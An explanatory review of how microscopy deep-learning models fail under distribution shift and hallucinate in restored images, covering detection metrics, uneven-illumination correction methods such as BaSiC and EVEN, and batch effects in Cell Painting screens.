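# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Failures and Hallucinations in Microscopy Models

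## Microscopy models, distribution shift and hallucination

Biologists and pathologists now routinely process microscope images with deep neural networks before interpreting them. A network may remove noise from images of living cells, add colour to unstained tissue, outline nuclei or sort cells into types. Developers train each network on example images, and its output is reliable only for images that resemble those examples. Images like the training examples are called in-distribution, and images unlike them are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A new microscope, a changed protocol or an unfamiliar cell type can make an image OOD. The network will still return an output in the usual format, and the output may look normal. To catch these failures, researchers try to flag either unfamiliar inputs or faulty outputs, which do not always occur together.

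### What the images record

A brightfield microscope shines light through a sample and records what reaches the camera. Most cells are nearly colourless and barely show against the background, so biologists stain them, as *On the use of deep learning for phase recovery* explains. To prepare stained tissue for brightfield imaging, laboratory staff preserve a piece of tissue chemically, set it in a block, cut thin sections and dye them, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. The resulting images show preparation faults as well as the dye. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* mentions folds, holes and poor stain colour among the faults that staff look for by eye.

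Fluorescence microscopy uses emitted light. Biologists attach fluorescent labels to chosen molecules, excite the labels with one colour of light and record the other colour that they give off. Brightness indicates roughly how much of the labelled molecule is present, and unlabelled structures stay dark. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Image Restoration*, write the recorded image as

i = o ⊗ f + n

Here o is the true distribution of the label and f is the point spread function, the small smudge that the optics make of a single point of light. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces every point of o with a copy of that smudge, and n is noise. In dim images, much of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons. Stronger illumination would reduce this noise, but light also bleaches the labels and harms living cells, so biologists often accept a poor image and try to repair it afterwards.

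### What the models do with them

Restoration networks attempt that repair by estimating o from i. Some remove noise, some sharpen, and some predict detail finer than the optics resolved. To train one, a biologist can image the same field twice, once dimly and once with a long exposure, and the network learns to turn the first image into the second. A well-known example is CARE (content-aware restoration), which performs well partly because it learns what the structures in its training images usually look like. Li and colleagues caution that the output of a resolution-enhancing network is at best a prediction, because the network cannot recover information that the input lacks.

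Virtual staining means predicting a stained image from an unstained or differently stained one. *Digital staining facilitates biomedical microscopy* describes networks that convert images of the tissue's own faint fluorescence, or of how the tissue delays light passing through it, into images that look like conventional stained slides.

A segmentation network assigns each pixel to an object or to the background, so software can count cells and measure their shapes. A classification network takes an image, often a crop around one cell, and returns a label such as "dividing" or "not dividing".

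### What training leaves open

Developers train all four kinds of network in broadly the same way. They choose a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from the ground truth (the reference image or label), and adjust the network's parameters θ to make the total small. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, give the standard form, which in plain notation is

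L(θ) = Σ loss(network output for input *k*, target *k*)

with the sum running over the training pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the average loss, an estimate of the loss to expect on fresh images from the same source.

Every term in that sum comes from a training image, so two networks can reach the same total and still behave quite differently on images from elsewhere. For example, the curves y = x and y = x + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) agree exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1, and never differ by more than 0.05 between 0 and 1, but at x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 18. An analyst who only had data from between 0 and 1 would have little basis for choosing one over the other.

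How a network behaves outside its training data depends on its architecture and the variety of its training set, but the training loss guarantees nothing there. *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis* (Laine, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues, 2021) shows that a modest change in the images can be enough to cause failure. It compares two CARE networks, one trained on images of cell nuclei and the other on images of actin, the protein filaments that help give a cell its shape. On noisy images of either structure, the matching network beat PureDenoise, a conventional denoising algorithm that involves no training, while the mismatched network failed to denoise the images correctly. The paper also reports that Cellpose, a popular segmentation network, did well on one brightfield image of migrating cells but poorly on another that looked similar. A later version of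 Cellpose, trained on additional data, improved the poor result.

Developers usually report performance on test images that they held back from training, which measures little beyond average performance on the original distribution. Even that average can be too high. *Hierarchy-Aware AI Nuclear Phenotyping*, a 2026 study of heart-muscle cells, points out that nuclei from one field of view share acquisition conditions, so splitting them between the training and test sets makes the network appear to generalise better than it does.

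### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is an image and y is its correct label, the training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which can change in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct labels for a given image, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a laboratory replaces an ageing lamp and every image comes out brighter. The correct label for a dividing cell is still "dividing", but the classifier now has to recognise the cell at a brightness absent from its training set.

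Label shift changes how common each class is, p(y), but not how each class looks, p(x | y). For example, a classifier might be trained on a culture in which 5% of cells are dividing, then applied after a drug has stalled cells in mid-division and raised that share to 40%. If an ambiguous cell's appearance is four times as likely for a dividing cell as for a resting one, the probability that it is dividing is about 17% in the original culture and about 73% in the treated one. The most likely class changes even though the image is identical. A detector that checks images one at a time can't detect this shift, because no single image is unusual.

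A novel class is one absent from the training labels, such as a third type of blood cell given to a classifier trained on only two. Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that must reject such inputs.

Field data tend to mix different types of distribution shift. In *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Capalbo, Letendre and colleagues (2026) photographed the silhouettes of millimetre-sized sea animals in the Gulf of Mexico, a Norwegian fjord and the Sargasso Sea. The water's optical properties and the animal communities both differed between sites, with jelly-like species especially common in the Sargasso Sea. A network trained at only one site would therefore have encountered both covariate shift and label shift at another.

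Shifts can also be classified by their source, whatever their statistical type. Technical shifts come from equipment and sample preparation, such as the lamp, objective, camera or staining protocol. Biological shifts come from the sample itself, such as a different tissue, a disease or a response to a drug. *MicroscopyMatching* (2026) describes laboratories as varying in both respects at once, since a new biological question often requires its own protocol and instrument. Biologists want a model to ignore technical shifts, including batch effects between experimental runs, but a biological shift may be what they are looking for. They cannot distinguish the two from a single OOD score, and correcting for a biological shift by mistake could remove the effect they want to study.

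### Confidence in the wrong class

Novel classes expose a weakness in the most obvious warning signal, the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(class *k*) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a network trained to distinguish cell type A from cell type B receives a cell of type C and outputs logits of 6 for A and 1 for B. Since exp(6) ≈ 403.4 and exp(1) ≈ 2.7, softmax gives type A a probability of 403.4 / 406.1, or 99.3%. This means only that the cell resembles A much more than it resembles B. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the classes the network was trained on, so none can go to C.

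With two classes, the softmax output depends only on the difference between the logits, here 5. Logits of −20 and −25 would also give 99.3%, even if every real A cell in the training set had produced a logit near 6. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might have shown that the cell resembled neither type. This helps explain a finding by Dai and colleagues, cited in *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor*, that raw logits are a more reliable sign of an OOD input than the softmax output.

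Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a very common family of networks, those that divide the input space into finitely many regions and compute a linear function within each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the logits and the gaps between them grow linearly, so confidence in one class approaches 100% in almost every direction. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of moderating confidence, does not prevent this, because the gaps keep growing.

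The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a maximum, as its authors acknowledge, so a classifier's overconfidence on real inputs has to be measured. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* did this in a field far from microscopy. It trained a network on five hand gestures and tested it on a sixth, for six choices of the missing gesture. Between 49.7% and 74.3% of the unknown gestures received a known label with confidence above 0.8. Average confidence was 0.76 to 0.83 on unknown gestures and 0.90 to 0.91 on known ones, so the score carried some information but was far from a reliable way to detect unknown gestures.

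### Hallucination in an output image

Unlike a classifier, a network that outputs an image can hallucinate. A hallucination is content in the output image that the sample does not contain, or real content that the network has removed or replaced, whether or not the result looks realistic. Heckel and colleagues use the word more narrowly, only for false features that look real. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot in the output alone, and plausible details, which a viewer can detect only by comparing the output with the ground truth.

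Hallucinations do more damage when they look plausible. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that increased the resolution of CT scans fourfold and drew two loops of bowel where the reference scan shows one continuous loop. *From Conventional Image Processing to Artificial Intelligence in Electron Microscopy* cites work by Vincent and colleagues in which denoising added columns of platinum atoms that were absent from the reference structure.

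Blur differs from hallucination because a reader can see that detail is missing. When a network deletes a thin filament and fills the gap with clean background, the image shows no sign of the loss. Wrong class labels and false segmentation outlines leave the original image intact, so a biologist can check them against it. Hallucination alters the image that the biologist would have used for checking, and the error carries over into any measurement made on it.

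Restoration is prone to hallucination because many different samples can produce the same recorded image. For example, if two neighbouring points each have brightness 5 and their light falls on a single camera pixel, the pixel records 10. A network that outputs 9 and 1 has invented a bright spot, but its output still matches the measurement because it adds up to 10. An output of 9 and 4 would be detectably wrong because it adds up to 13. The network's prior, which is what it learned in training about typical images, determines which of the matching outputs it produces.

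If the new samples differ from the training samples, the prior is wrong for them, and this distribution shift can cause hallucinations. Hallucinations can also arise with in-distribution inputs, according to theoretical work by Gottschling and colleagues that Heckel and colleagues cite. A model may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and experiments on virtual tissue staining likewise distinguish between inputs that are out of distribution and outputs that are hallucinated.

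Standard quality measures can miss hallucinations even when a reference image is available. Heckel and colleagues report that the organisers of a 2020 MRI reconstruction competition found hallucinations in many of the top-performing entries, and that scores on the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are, did not reflect them. Some of these hallucinations made abnormal anatomy look normal. A false structure covering a few dozen pixels barely changes an average over the whole image.

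### Detectors and how to judge them

A detector gives each case a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases, and flags those that score above a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the user has to pick a compromise. Kc and colleagues describe this tradeoff for their hallucination detector, which compares small patches of a restored image with a reference. With a more aggressive threshold, it flags more patches as hallucinated, but more of those flags are wrong.

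Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the detector in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two bad images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one bad and one good image, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

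A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly in practice, because AUC does not depend on how rare failures are. If 50 of 1,000 images are bad, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 45 of them but also flags 95 good images, so about two in three flags are false.

The figures also depend on what counts as bad. Participants at a Dagstuhl seminar on bioimage analysis observed that the same denoising model may be trustworthy in a study that only counts nuclei but much less so in one that measures their shape.

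Once a detector has flagged a case, the software can abstain, withholding the output and leaving the case to a person or a new measurement. Abstention lowers the error rate among the remaining outputs, but the software answers fewer cases. A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. *Integrating machine learning, deep learning, and image analysis for seed species classification* reports that a fixed confidence threshold for rejecting unknown species worked well with some classifier types and may be unworkable with others.

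Detectors differ mainly in the score they use. Classifier confidence is the largest softmax probability, and a low value flags the image. Distance in latent space measures how far the network's internal activations for a new image lie from those for the training images. Ensemble disagreement measures the differences between the outputs of a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same task. Li and colleagues note that CARE networks gave obviously dissimilar restorations of the same fly-wing images. Reconstruction error relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and that is expected to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Measurement consistency puts a restored image back through a model of the optics and compares the result with what the camera recorded. This check would catch the output of 9 and 4 but pass the output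 of 9 and 1.

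## Uneven illumination

Microscopes rarely light the whole field of view evenly. Most images are brightest near the centre and darken towards the edges, a pattern called shading or vignetting. *Automatic optimization of flat-field corrections by evaluation and enhancement (EVEN)* (Corbetta, Calvarese et al., 2026) describes it as present in every image from an optical microscope. A person may hardly notice it, but it makes a cell's recorded brightness depend on where the cell lies in the image. The pattern differs between instruments and even between plates, so it can cause a distribution shift.

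### The shading model

Peng, Thorn and colleagues (2017), in *A BaSiC tool for background and shading correction of optical microscopy images*, model the brightness recorded at position x as

I(x) = S(x)·F(x) + D(x)

F is the true signal, the brightness the sample would have had under even lighting. S is the shading, or flat field, which multiplies the signal and equals 1 at the brightest point. D is the dark offset, or dark field, which adds the same amount whatever the sample contains.

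S comes from the light source, the lenses and anything else in the light path. In *Pipeline for illumination correction of images for high-throughput microscopy*, Singh, Bray and colleagues (2014) mention dust, as well as filters that are uneven from manufacture or have burned in with use. Each colour of light has its own S because its optical path differs. In two-photon microscopy, the signal grows with the square of the light intensity, so a corner that receives 70% of the light gives 49% of the signal.

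D consists mainly of the camera's built-in offset and its thermal noise, both present in total darkness. Peng, Thorn and colleagues also count stray light as part of D. Light leaks are common enough that one microscopy foundation model, a large network trained without task labels, has learned internal features that respond to them. The microscope's own light excites fluorescence in the culture medium, so *Exploiting fluctuations in gene expression to detect causal interactions between genes* includes this fluorescence in the term that S multiplies, and subtracting D does not remove it.

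Variation in illumination can be as large as the biological effects under study. Singh and colleagues found that brightness still varied by 10–30% across images that the microscope's software had already corrected. *CellProfiler*, the paper behind a widely used image analysis program, reports that illumination often varies more than 1.5-fold across the field. DNA content only doubles during the cell cycle, so a nucleus with doubled DNA appears to have only 1.33 times the normal amount where the light is 1.5 times weaker.

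Suppose D = 0 and a program counts anything brighter than 650 as a nucleus. A nucleus with a true intensity of 900 lies in a corner where S = 0.7. The camera records 0.7 × 900 = 630, so the program misses the nucleus. Dividing by S gives 630 / 0.7 = 900, and the program detects it.

If D is 100, the camera records 730 instead of 630. Dividing 730 by 0.7 gives 1,043 rather than 900, so the program has to subtract D before dividing. Even a perfect correction leaves the corner noisier than the centre. If each unit of brightness is one photon, random variation in photon arrival is about ±30 for a nucleus recorded at 900 and ±25 for one recorded at 630. Dividing by 0.7 increases that ±25 to ±36.

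Many pipelines rescale each image before giving it to a network, but this does not correct uneven illumination. Rescaling replaces I with aI + b, using the same a and b at every pixel. Two nuclei of true intensity 900, recorded as 900 at the centre and 630 in the corner, become 900a + b and 630a + b. They differ by 270a, which is zero only if a is zero, and then the whole image is blank. Removing the gradient requires a multiplier that changes with position, as 1/S(x) does.

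*Endomicroscopic AI-driven morphochemical imaging and fs-laser ablation for selective tumor identification* stitched small image tiles into a picture of a whole tissue section and rescaled it by its brightness percentiles. The dark tile edges still formed a visible grid, which the researchers corrected because it could affect their network's predictions. BatchBench, a benchmark for Cell Painting (an assay that stains several cell compartments at once so that treatments can be compared by cell appearance), has a step misleadingly named "illumination correction" that only clips the brightest pixels.

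### How shading changes a model's output

The simplest consequence is missed cells. In experiments for *DeepSynth*, a network that segments nuclei in three dimensions, the conventional program CellProfiler segmented the dark corners poorly on its default settings, so the researchers added an illumination correction. Lowering the threshold would have been a poor substitute. In the example above, a threshold of 600 recovers the corner nucleus, but the program now merges any two nuclei at the centre separated by a gap of brightness 620.

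Segmentation networks use more than a brightness threshold, but shading also weakens the edges they rely on. A cell with an intensity of 900 on a background of 300 differs from it by 600 at the centre of the image, but by only 420 where S = 0.7. *CellBinDB*, a comparison of segmentation models on a large annotated dataset, found that most models did much worse on images with weak edges than on those with medium or strong edges, which gave similar results. Shading may therefore matter much more in faint images than in high-contrast ones. This is a correlation across existing images, though, and faint images may be hard to segment for other reasons.

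Shading also distorts measurements of cells that the software has found correctly. Two identical cells can differ in total intensity, and a classifier that uses intensity may assign them to different classes.

A classifier can also learn position as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the biology. Suppose a laboratory always puts untreated cells in the outer wells of a plate, which come out slightly darker in the images. A network can then separate treated from untreated cells by brightness alone. It will do well on held-out images from the same plates and fail on plates with a different layout.

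Lu, Schormann and colleagues (2019), in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, built a dataset that bears on this. It contains 132,209 images of single mouse cells, each with one of seven fluorescent proteins, and the task is to identify the protein. One network trained on it, DeepLoc, had these error rates:

| Test images | Error |
|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training plates | 1.2% |
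| Border wells of the same plates | 1.5% |
| Plates from other days | 7.4% |
| A plate from another day and another microscope | 5.4% |

The small increase for border wells is only limited reassurance, because the arrangement of proteins differed from plate to plate and well position therefore predicted the label poorly. A screen with a fixed layout lacks this protection. On the other microscope, most of the loss in accuracy was in one class, the early endosome, a small compartment that sorts material entering the cell. DeepLoc recognised 98.9% of these cells in the held-out images but 68.4% on the other microscope, where every other class stayed above 97%. Lu and colleagues suggest that cell shape or microscope illumination may have differed, but these explanations cannot be distinguished with this dataset.

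### Tests with artificial degradation

To measure the effect of shading alone, a researcher could multiply labelled images by a known shading pattern S and run the model again. Few published tests do this, and most instead change the brightness of the whole image uniformly or add blur or noise.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes fairly close to testing uneven illumination. It tested a UNet++ segmentation network under changes in brightness, contrast, gamma (a nonlinear brightness adjustment) and stain colour, as well as blur, noise and JPEG compression. Blur, noise and compression did little harm, while strong changes in contrast, brightness and colour did more. The strongest contrast change reduced the Dice score (the overlap between predicted and true areas, from 0 to 1) to 0.88. The equivalent score for cell boundaries fell to 0.26, so a network can cover roughly the right area and still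 draw poor outlines. The ranking of these changes by harm depends on how strong the researchers made each one, since there is no natural way to match a level of blur to a level of contrast.

Lens faults are another source of blur. In *Practical Guidelines for Cell Segmentation Models Under Optical Aberrations in Microscopy*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) convolved clean cell images with simulated point spread functions of imperfect optics, then tested several segmentation models, including Cellpose 2.0. At a given strength, the kind of lens fault made little difference to the accuracy of two versions of Mask R-CNN, another segmentation network. Cellpose 2.0 worked well on images of crowded, irregular cells when the faults were minor.

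Newer models may cope better with dim images. *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data* (Miao, Surguladze et al., 2026) compared an older Cellpose model, cyto3, with three models built on Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation network: Cellpose-SAM, CellSAM and μSAM (Segment Anything for Microscopy). The researchers divided fluorescence images of cultured lung cancer cells into groups with high and low signal-to-noise ratios. Cyto3 did much worse on the noisier images, often outlining only the nucleus, while the other three stayed accurate.

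Results in tissue sections were more mixed. Around blood vessels, where many nuclei are dim, μSAM and CellSAM found nearly all the cells, but the two Cellpose models, Cellpose-SAM and cyto3, missed many. Both were also sensitive to blur. μSAM detected dim nuclei well, but it sometimes outlined weak signals that were probably noise. The researchers sorted real images by quality, so the test was realistic but did not separate the possible causes of error.

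Cameron, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging multimodal microscopy to optimize deep learning models for cell segmentation*, tested a more extreme loss of signal by replacing fluorescence channels with black images. Networks trained only with fluorescence, or only without it, failed on the other kind of input. Networks trained with blank channels 40–60% of the time were the most consistent. In the same study, adding brightfield images from above and below the focal plane slightly improved segmentation, because defocus creates bright or dark bands at cell edges. The best distance from the focal plane depended on cell thickness.

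Broad benchmarks can hide the effect of illumination. *BioFuse*, which combines features from several biomedical foundation models, reports results on medical images with many kinds of artificial corruption. Its error was 1.2% on clean blood cell images, but on corrupted ones it was 2.1 times that of AlexNet, a much older network. On corrupted tissue pathology images, its error was about half AlexNet's. These figures average over all the corruptions, so we cannot tell from them how much of the error came from lighting.

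Simulated lighting faults can also differ from real ones. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, a study of plant disease photographs, found that classifiers trained on ordinary images scored 0.47–0.61 on artificially overexposed photographs but 0.95–0.98 on photographs that really were overlit. Anyone who relied on the artificial test would have expected a failure that did not occur with real overlighting.

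The most direct evidence about shading comes from experiments that remove it. Singh and colleagues took a public set of images of drug-treated cells and compared results with and without shading correction. In one experiment they used the brightness of tubulin, a protein of the cell skeleton, to distinguish cells treated with the cancer drug Taxol from untreated ones. They scored the separation with a modified form of the Z′-factor, whose standard definition is

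Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₁ + σ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average readings of the two groups and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. A value near 1 means clean separation, and a negative value means that the groups overlap too much for a usable test. Correction raised the score from −0.57 to −0.40, an improvement that still left the test unusable.

In the second experiment, they used hundreds of measurements per cell to classify drugs by how the drugs act on cells. Accuracy was 84% without the correction and rose by 6% with it. The classifier compared conventional measurements, so the gain may differ for a deep network. The microscope had already applied its own correction to the images, so the experiment measured only the harm from the remaining shading.

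Corbetta and colleagues ran Cellpose on stitched images of cultured human cells before and after correcting uneven illumination. Cellpose outlined more cells after correction, especially at the dark borders between tiles, but they caution that a higher count does not always mean better segmentation. They also simulated shading at five strengths. If the light is centred on the tile, the corners are about 84% as bright as the centre at the weakest strength and about 21% as bright at the strongest. Corbetta and colleagues used these simulated images to test a measure of shading, not Cellpose.

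### Correcting images after acquisition

The obvious way to correct for S is to photograph something uniform, such as a fluorescent dye solution, and divide later images by the result. The operator finds D by recording images with the light off. *Multiplexed embryo profiling links cellular state to zygotic genome activation* did both, using a mixture of four dyes for S and an average of 100 laser-off images for D.

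Reference images work well when used carefully. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which these images reduced variation from 20–30% to about 5%. But users often apply an old reference after the optics have changed, or use one reference for every colour. The dye may also behave differently in solution than inside a cell.

Retrospective correction avoids these problems by estimating S from the experiment's own images. Singh and colleagues average all the images of one colour channel from one plate. They smooth the average with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the window around it, in their case 500 pixels wide. They then divide every image by the smoothed average.

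The method works because averaging the shading model over many images gives

average I(x) = S(x) · average F(x) + D(x)

If cells are equally likely to land anywhere, the average of F is the same at every position, so the average image has the same shape as S as long as D is small. Smoothing removes the remaining traces of individual cells. If bright blotches are still visible, the smoothing window is too small or the images contain an artefact.

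This reasoning fails when cell density is uneven. Suppose cells gather at the centre of each field, so that the average true signal there is 20% higher than in the corner. The method then estimates the corner's shading as 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.583 instead of 0.7, and corrects the corner nucleus recorded at 630 to 630 / 0.583 = 1,080 instead of its true 900. Singh and colleagues therefore check that cell density is uniform across the field before they trust the result.

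Using too few images causes a different error. Suppose cells have a brightness of 900, the background has a brightness of 100, and a cell covers a given pixel in 20% of images. The long-run average at that pixel is 260. The average of five images is typically off by about 143, or 55%. With 100 images, the typical error falls to about 32, or 12%. Smoothing reduces both errors, but works poorly if single cells or colonies are large compared with the smoothing window.

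BaSiC, the tool from Peng, Thorn and colleagues, needs fewer images. At each pixel position it first sorts the values across the image stack from dimmest to brightest, so that bright cells and debris collect in the last few sorted images. It then describes each sorted image as

B·S(x) + D(x) + R(x)

where B is one overall brightness for that image, and the remainder R holds whatever the smooth background cannot explain. The program searches for smooth S and D that leave R near zero at most pixels. It penalises the absolute size of R instead of its square, which limits the influence of a few very bright specks. It then computes the corrected image as (I − D)/S. For time-lapse movies it also goes back to the unsorted images, estimates each frame's background level and removes any drift.

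In tests on synthetic images, BaSiC needed about 10 images to reach the accuracy that CIDRE, an earlier method, reached with 100. On real images, it reduced shading with as few as five images, and with about 100 it matched reference-image methods on average. The correction can change a biological conclusion. In movies of developing blood cells, the protein PU.1 showed no obvious change in either of two cell lineages before correction. After correction, it increased two- to fivefold in one lineage and stayed roughly constant in the other.

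BaSiC still relies on the cells being in different places in different images. If a single cell stays at the centre throughout a movie, the program treats its brightness as shading and removes part of the real signal. Peng, Thorn and colleagues suggest using frames further apart in time and checking the estimated S before applying it. A smooth S usually indicates a good correction, while local bumps suggest that the cells have affected the estimate. In fluorescence images where cells cover more than half the field, the program can also wrongly treat the cells' brightness as the background level.

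*Universal consensus 3D segmentation of cells from 2D segmented stacks* corrects a single image by dividing it by a heavily blurred copy of itself and multiplying by the mean brightness. The blurred copy also contains any large real structure, so a dense colony on one side of the field comes out too dim. *Single Image-Based Vignetting Correction for Improving the Consistency of Neural Activity Analysis* fits the shading to background patches instead, which helps only if the image has enough background.

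No correction method is best for every image. Corbetta and colleagues applied BaSiC, CIDRE and a third method, which works on the repeating frequencies that a tile grid creates, to each colour channel of the same tissue images. Their program, EVEN, scores the results and keeps the best one for each channel. For one tissue section, it chose CIDRE for two channels and the frequency method for the third. EVEN cannot correct shading that all three methods leave behind.

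### Checks that raise an alarm

The estimated shading profiles are also useful for quality control, and Singh and colleagues recommend comparing them between plates. A sudden change that persists over several plates can indicate a hardware fault, while one odd profile may come from a single image with very bright debris. Some variation between plates is normal, so an analyst needs a series of normal plates to know how much to expect.

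EVEN can also check images directly. Its measures include the share of an image's total brightness that lies near the tile edges, which falls as shading gets stronger, and the regular grid pattern in stitched images. On the data used to develop it, EVEN recognised 95% of good images but only 67% of shaded ones. On new tissue images, where the researchers judged quality by eye, it recognised 84% of good images and 62% of shaded ones.

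A more direct check is whether a model's predictions depend on position. An analyst can pool all the images from a plate, divide the field into regions of equal size and count the predicted cells in each. Suppose the central region has 400 cells and a corner has 310. If cells landed independently and evenly, the difference of 90 would be about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. But cells often cluster, which makes large differences more likely by chance, and they may really be denser at the centre. If the difference disappears after shading correction, the model probably missed cells in the corner. The same comparison works for average intensity or the share of cells in each class, and it can also be made across wells.

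If neighbouring tiles overlap, the analyst can also compare two images of the same cell. A narrow overlap is a weak test, however, because both images come from the edges of tiles, and they will match if those edges are equally dark.

Other checks test for defocus and overexposure. *A phenomics approach for antiviral drug discovery* measured focus and brightness in every image and flagged those more than five standard deviations from the median. It also removed images that failed either of two fixed limits. One was on the share of pixels at maximum brightness, a sign of saturation, and the other was on how quickly the image's frequency spectrum falls off toward fine detail, which happens faster in a blurred image. Together, the checks flagged 95 images.

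Outlier checks of this kind are good at finding a few bad images among many good ones, but they can't find shading that affects every image on the plate equally, because no image stands out.

Saturation needs a separate check because shading correction can't repair it. Suppose a camera can record values up to 4,095, and two nuclei both have a true brightness of 6,000. The one at the centre saturates at 4,095. The other lies in a corner where S = 0.6, so the camera records 3,600, and correction restores it to 6,000. The corrected image shows two equally bright nuclei as very different, and the error is in the best-lit part of the field.

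## Batch effects in Cell Painting screens

Shading is one of many reasons why two plates of identical cells can give different images. Cell Painting screens are subject to shading and most of the other causes, because they compare thousands of treatments on plates that laboratories prepare over months or years. *Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling* (Ravi, Vadvalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assay, in which six fluorescent dyes mark eight parts of the cell and a microscope records the dyes in four or five colour channels. A network then identifies the treatment, or how a drug acts, from the cells' appearance. It may do this well on plates from its training set but badly on plates that the same laboratory prepares a few weeks later.

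### Laboratory, batch, plate and well

Much of the evidence comes from JUMP-CP, a public collection of Cell Painting images from 13 laboratories, covering more than 100,000 chemical and genetic treatments. Each image is labeled with its laboratory, experimental batch and plate. Plates are nested within batches and batches within laboratories, and different factors vary at each level.

| Level | What tends to vary |
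|---|---|
| Laboratory | Microscope, staining protocol, working routine |
| Batch | Date, cell stock, reagents, temperature |
| Plate | Staining strength, illumination, choice of treatments |
| Well | Position on the plate, cell density, evaporation near the border |

An image from a new laboratory also comes from a new batch, plate and well, so variation at all four levels can make it differ from the training images.

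Screens include two kinds of control wells. Negative controls hold cells that receive only DMSO, the solvent for the drugs. Positive controls hold cells treated with drugs that have strong, well-known effects. Every JUMP-CP plate has both, so an analyst can compare them directly across the whole screen, unlike compounds that appear on only a few plates.

### Confounding by batch

Suppose a laboratory images drug-treated cells in batch 1 and untreated cells in batch 2. The image background has a brightness of 100 in batch 1 and 140 in batch 2. A classifier that labels an image "drug" whenever the background is below 120 gets every training image and every held-out image from these batches right, so the usual held-out test can't show that it relies on background brightness rather than the cells.

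The laboratory then images equal numbers of treated and untreated cells in a third batch, where the background is 110. The classifier outputs "drug" every time and is right 50% of the time. If the background were 160, it would output "untreated" every time, with the same accuracy.

Statisticians call this confounding, because the batch affects the image and is correlated with the label. When the confounding is complete, no later correction can undo it. If treated nuclei in batch 1 are 30 units brighter than untreated nuclei in batch 2, the drug may have added all 30, or it may have added 50 while the batch took away 20. Subtracting each batch's average brightness would remove the drug's effect along with the batch's. A few untreated wells in batch 1 would separate the two effects. If their nuclei are 20 units dimmer than the untreated nuclei in batch 2, the drug added 50.

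Putting every treatment in every batch would prevent confounding between treatment and batch, but large drug libraries don't fit in a single batch. Pernice, Doron and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Distribution Generalization via Interventional Style Transfer in Single-Cell Microscopy*, describe most large imaging datasets as sparse, with each treatment present in only some of the batches. Treatment and batch are then partly confounded, and a network can raise its training accuracy by learning batch signatures along with real biology.

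### Early evidence

In 2011 Lior Shamir reported that a classifier could sort microscope images into their classes using the background. High accuracy on such images does not prove that a method has recognised anything about the cells.

Lu and colleagues used the COOS dataset of 2019 to test classifiers built on four kinds of image feature, from simple texture measurements to the activations of deep networks. Like DeepLoc, every classifier performed worse on plates from other days. Ranking models by their error on held-out images could also be misleading. One simple classifier, using features from a network trained on the cell images without labels, had an error of 1.4% on held-out images and 9.2% on plates from other days. The same kind of classifier had errors of 3.9% and 8.0% with features from VGG16, a network trained on everyday photographs.

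The mistakes also differed between shifts. On plates from other days, classifiers mostly confused the early endosome with the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes that spreads through the cell. In images from the other microscope, they confused it with the Golgi, a compact stack of membranes near the nucleus. Good performance on one new batch is therefore limited evidence that a classifier will perform well on the next.

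Pernice and colleagues ran a harder test of this with GRID, a set of 17,030 images of skin cells from healthy people and from patients with eight inherited diseases. They trained networks to identify the disease, then tested them on sections of plates, whole plates or whole series absent from training. A series is a full repeat of the experiment from freshly thawed cells. The scores below are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives and gives each class equal weight.

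| Method | Held-out images | New plate sections | New plates | New series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Symphony | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Interventional style transfer | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Random guessing among nine equally common categories would score about 0.11, so the uncorrected network had learned almost nothing that carried over to new material. Symphony, which adjusts a trained network's features to remove batch differences, did not help. Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the batch, gave the best held-out score but was no better than the uncorrected network on new material.

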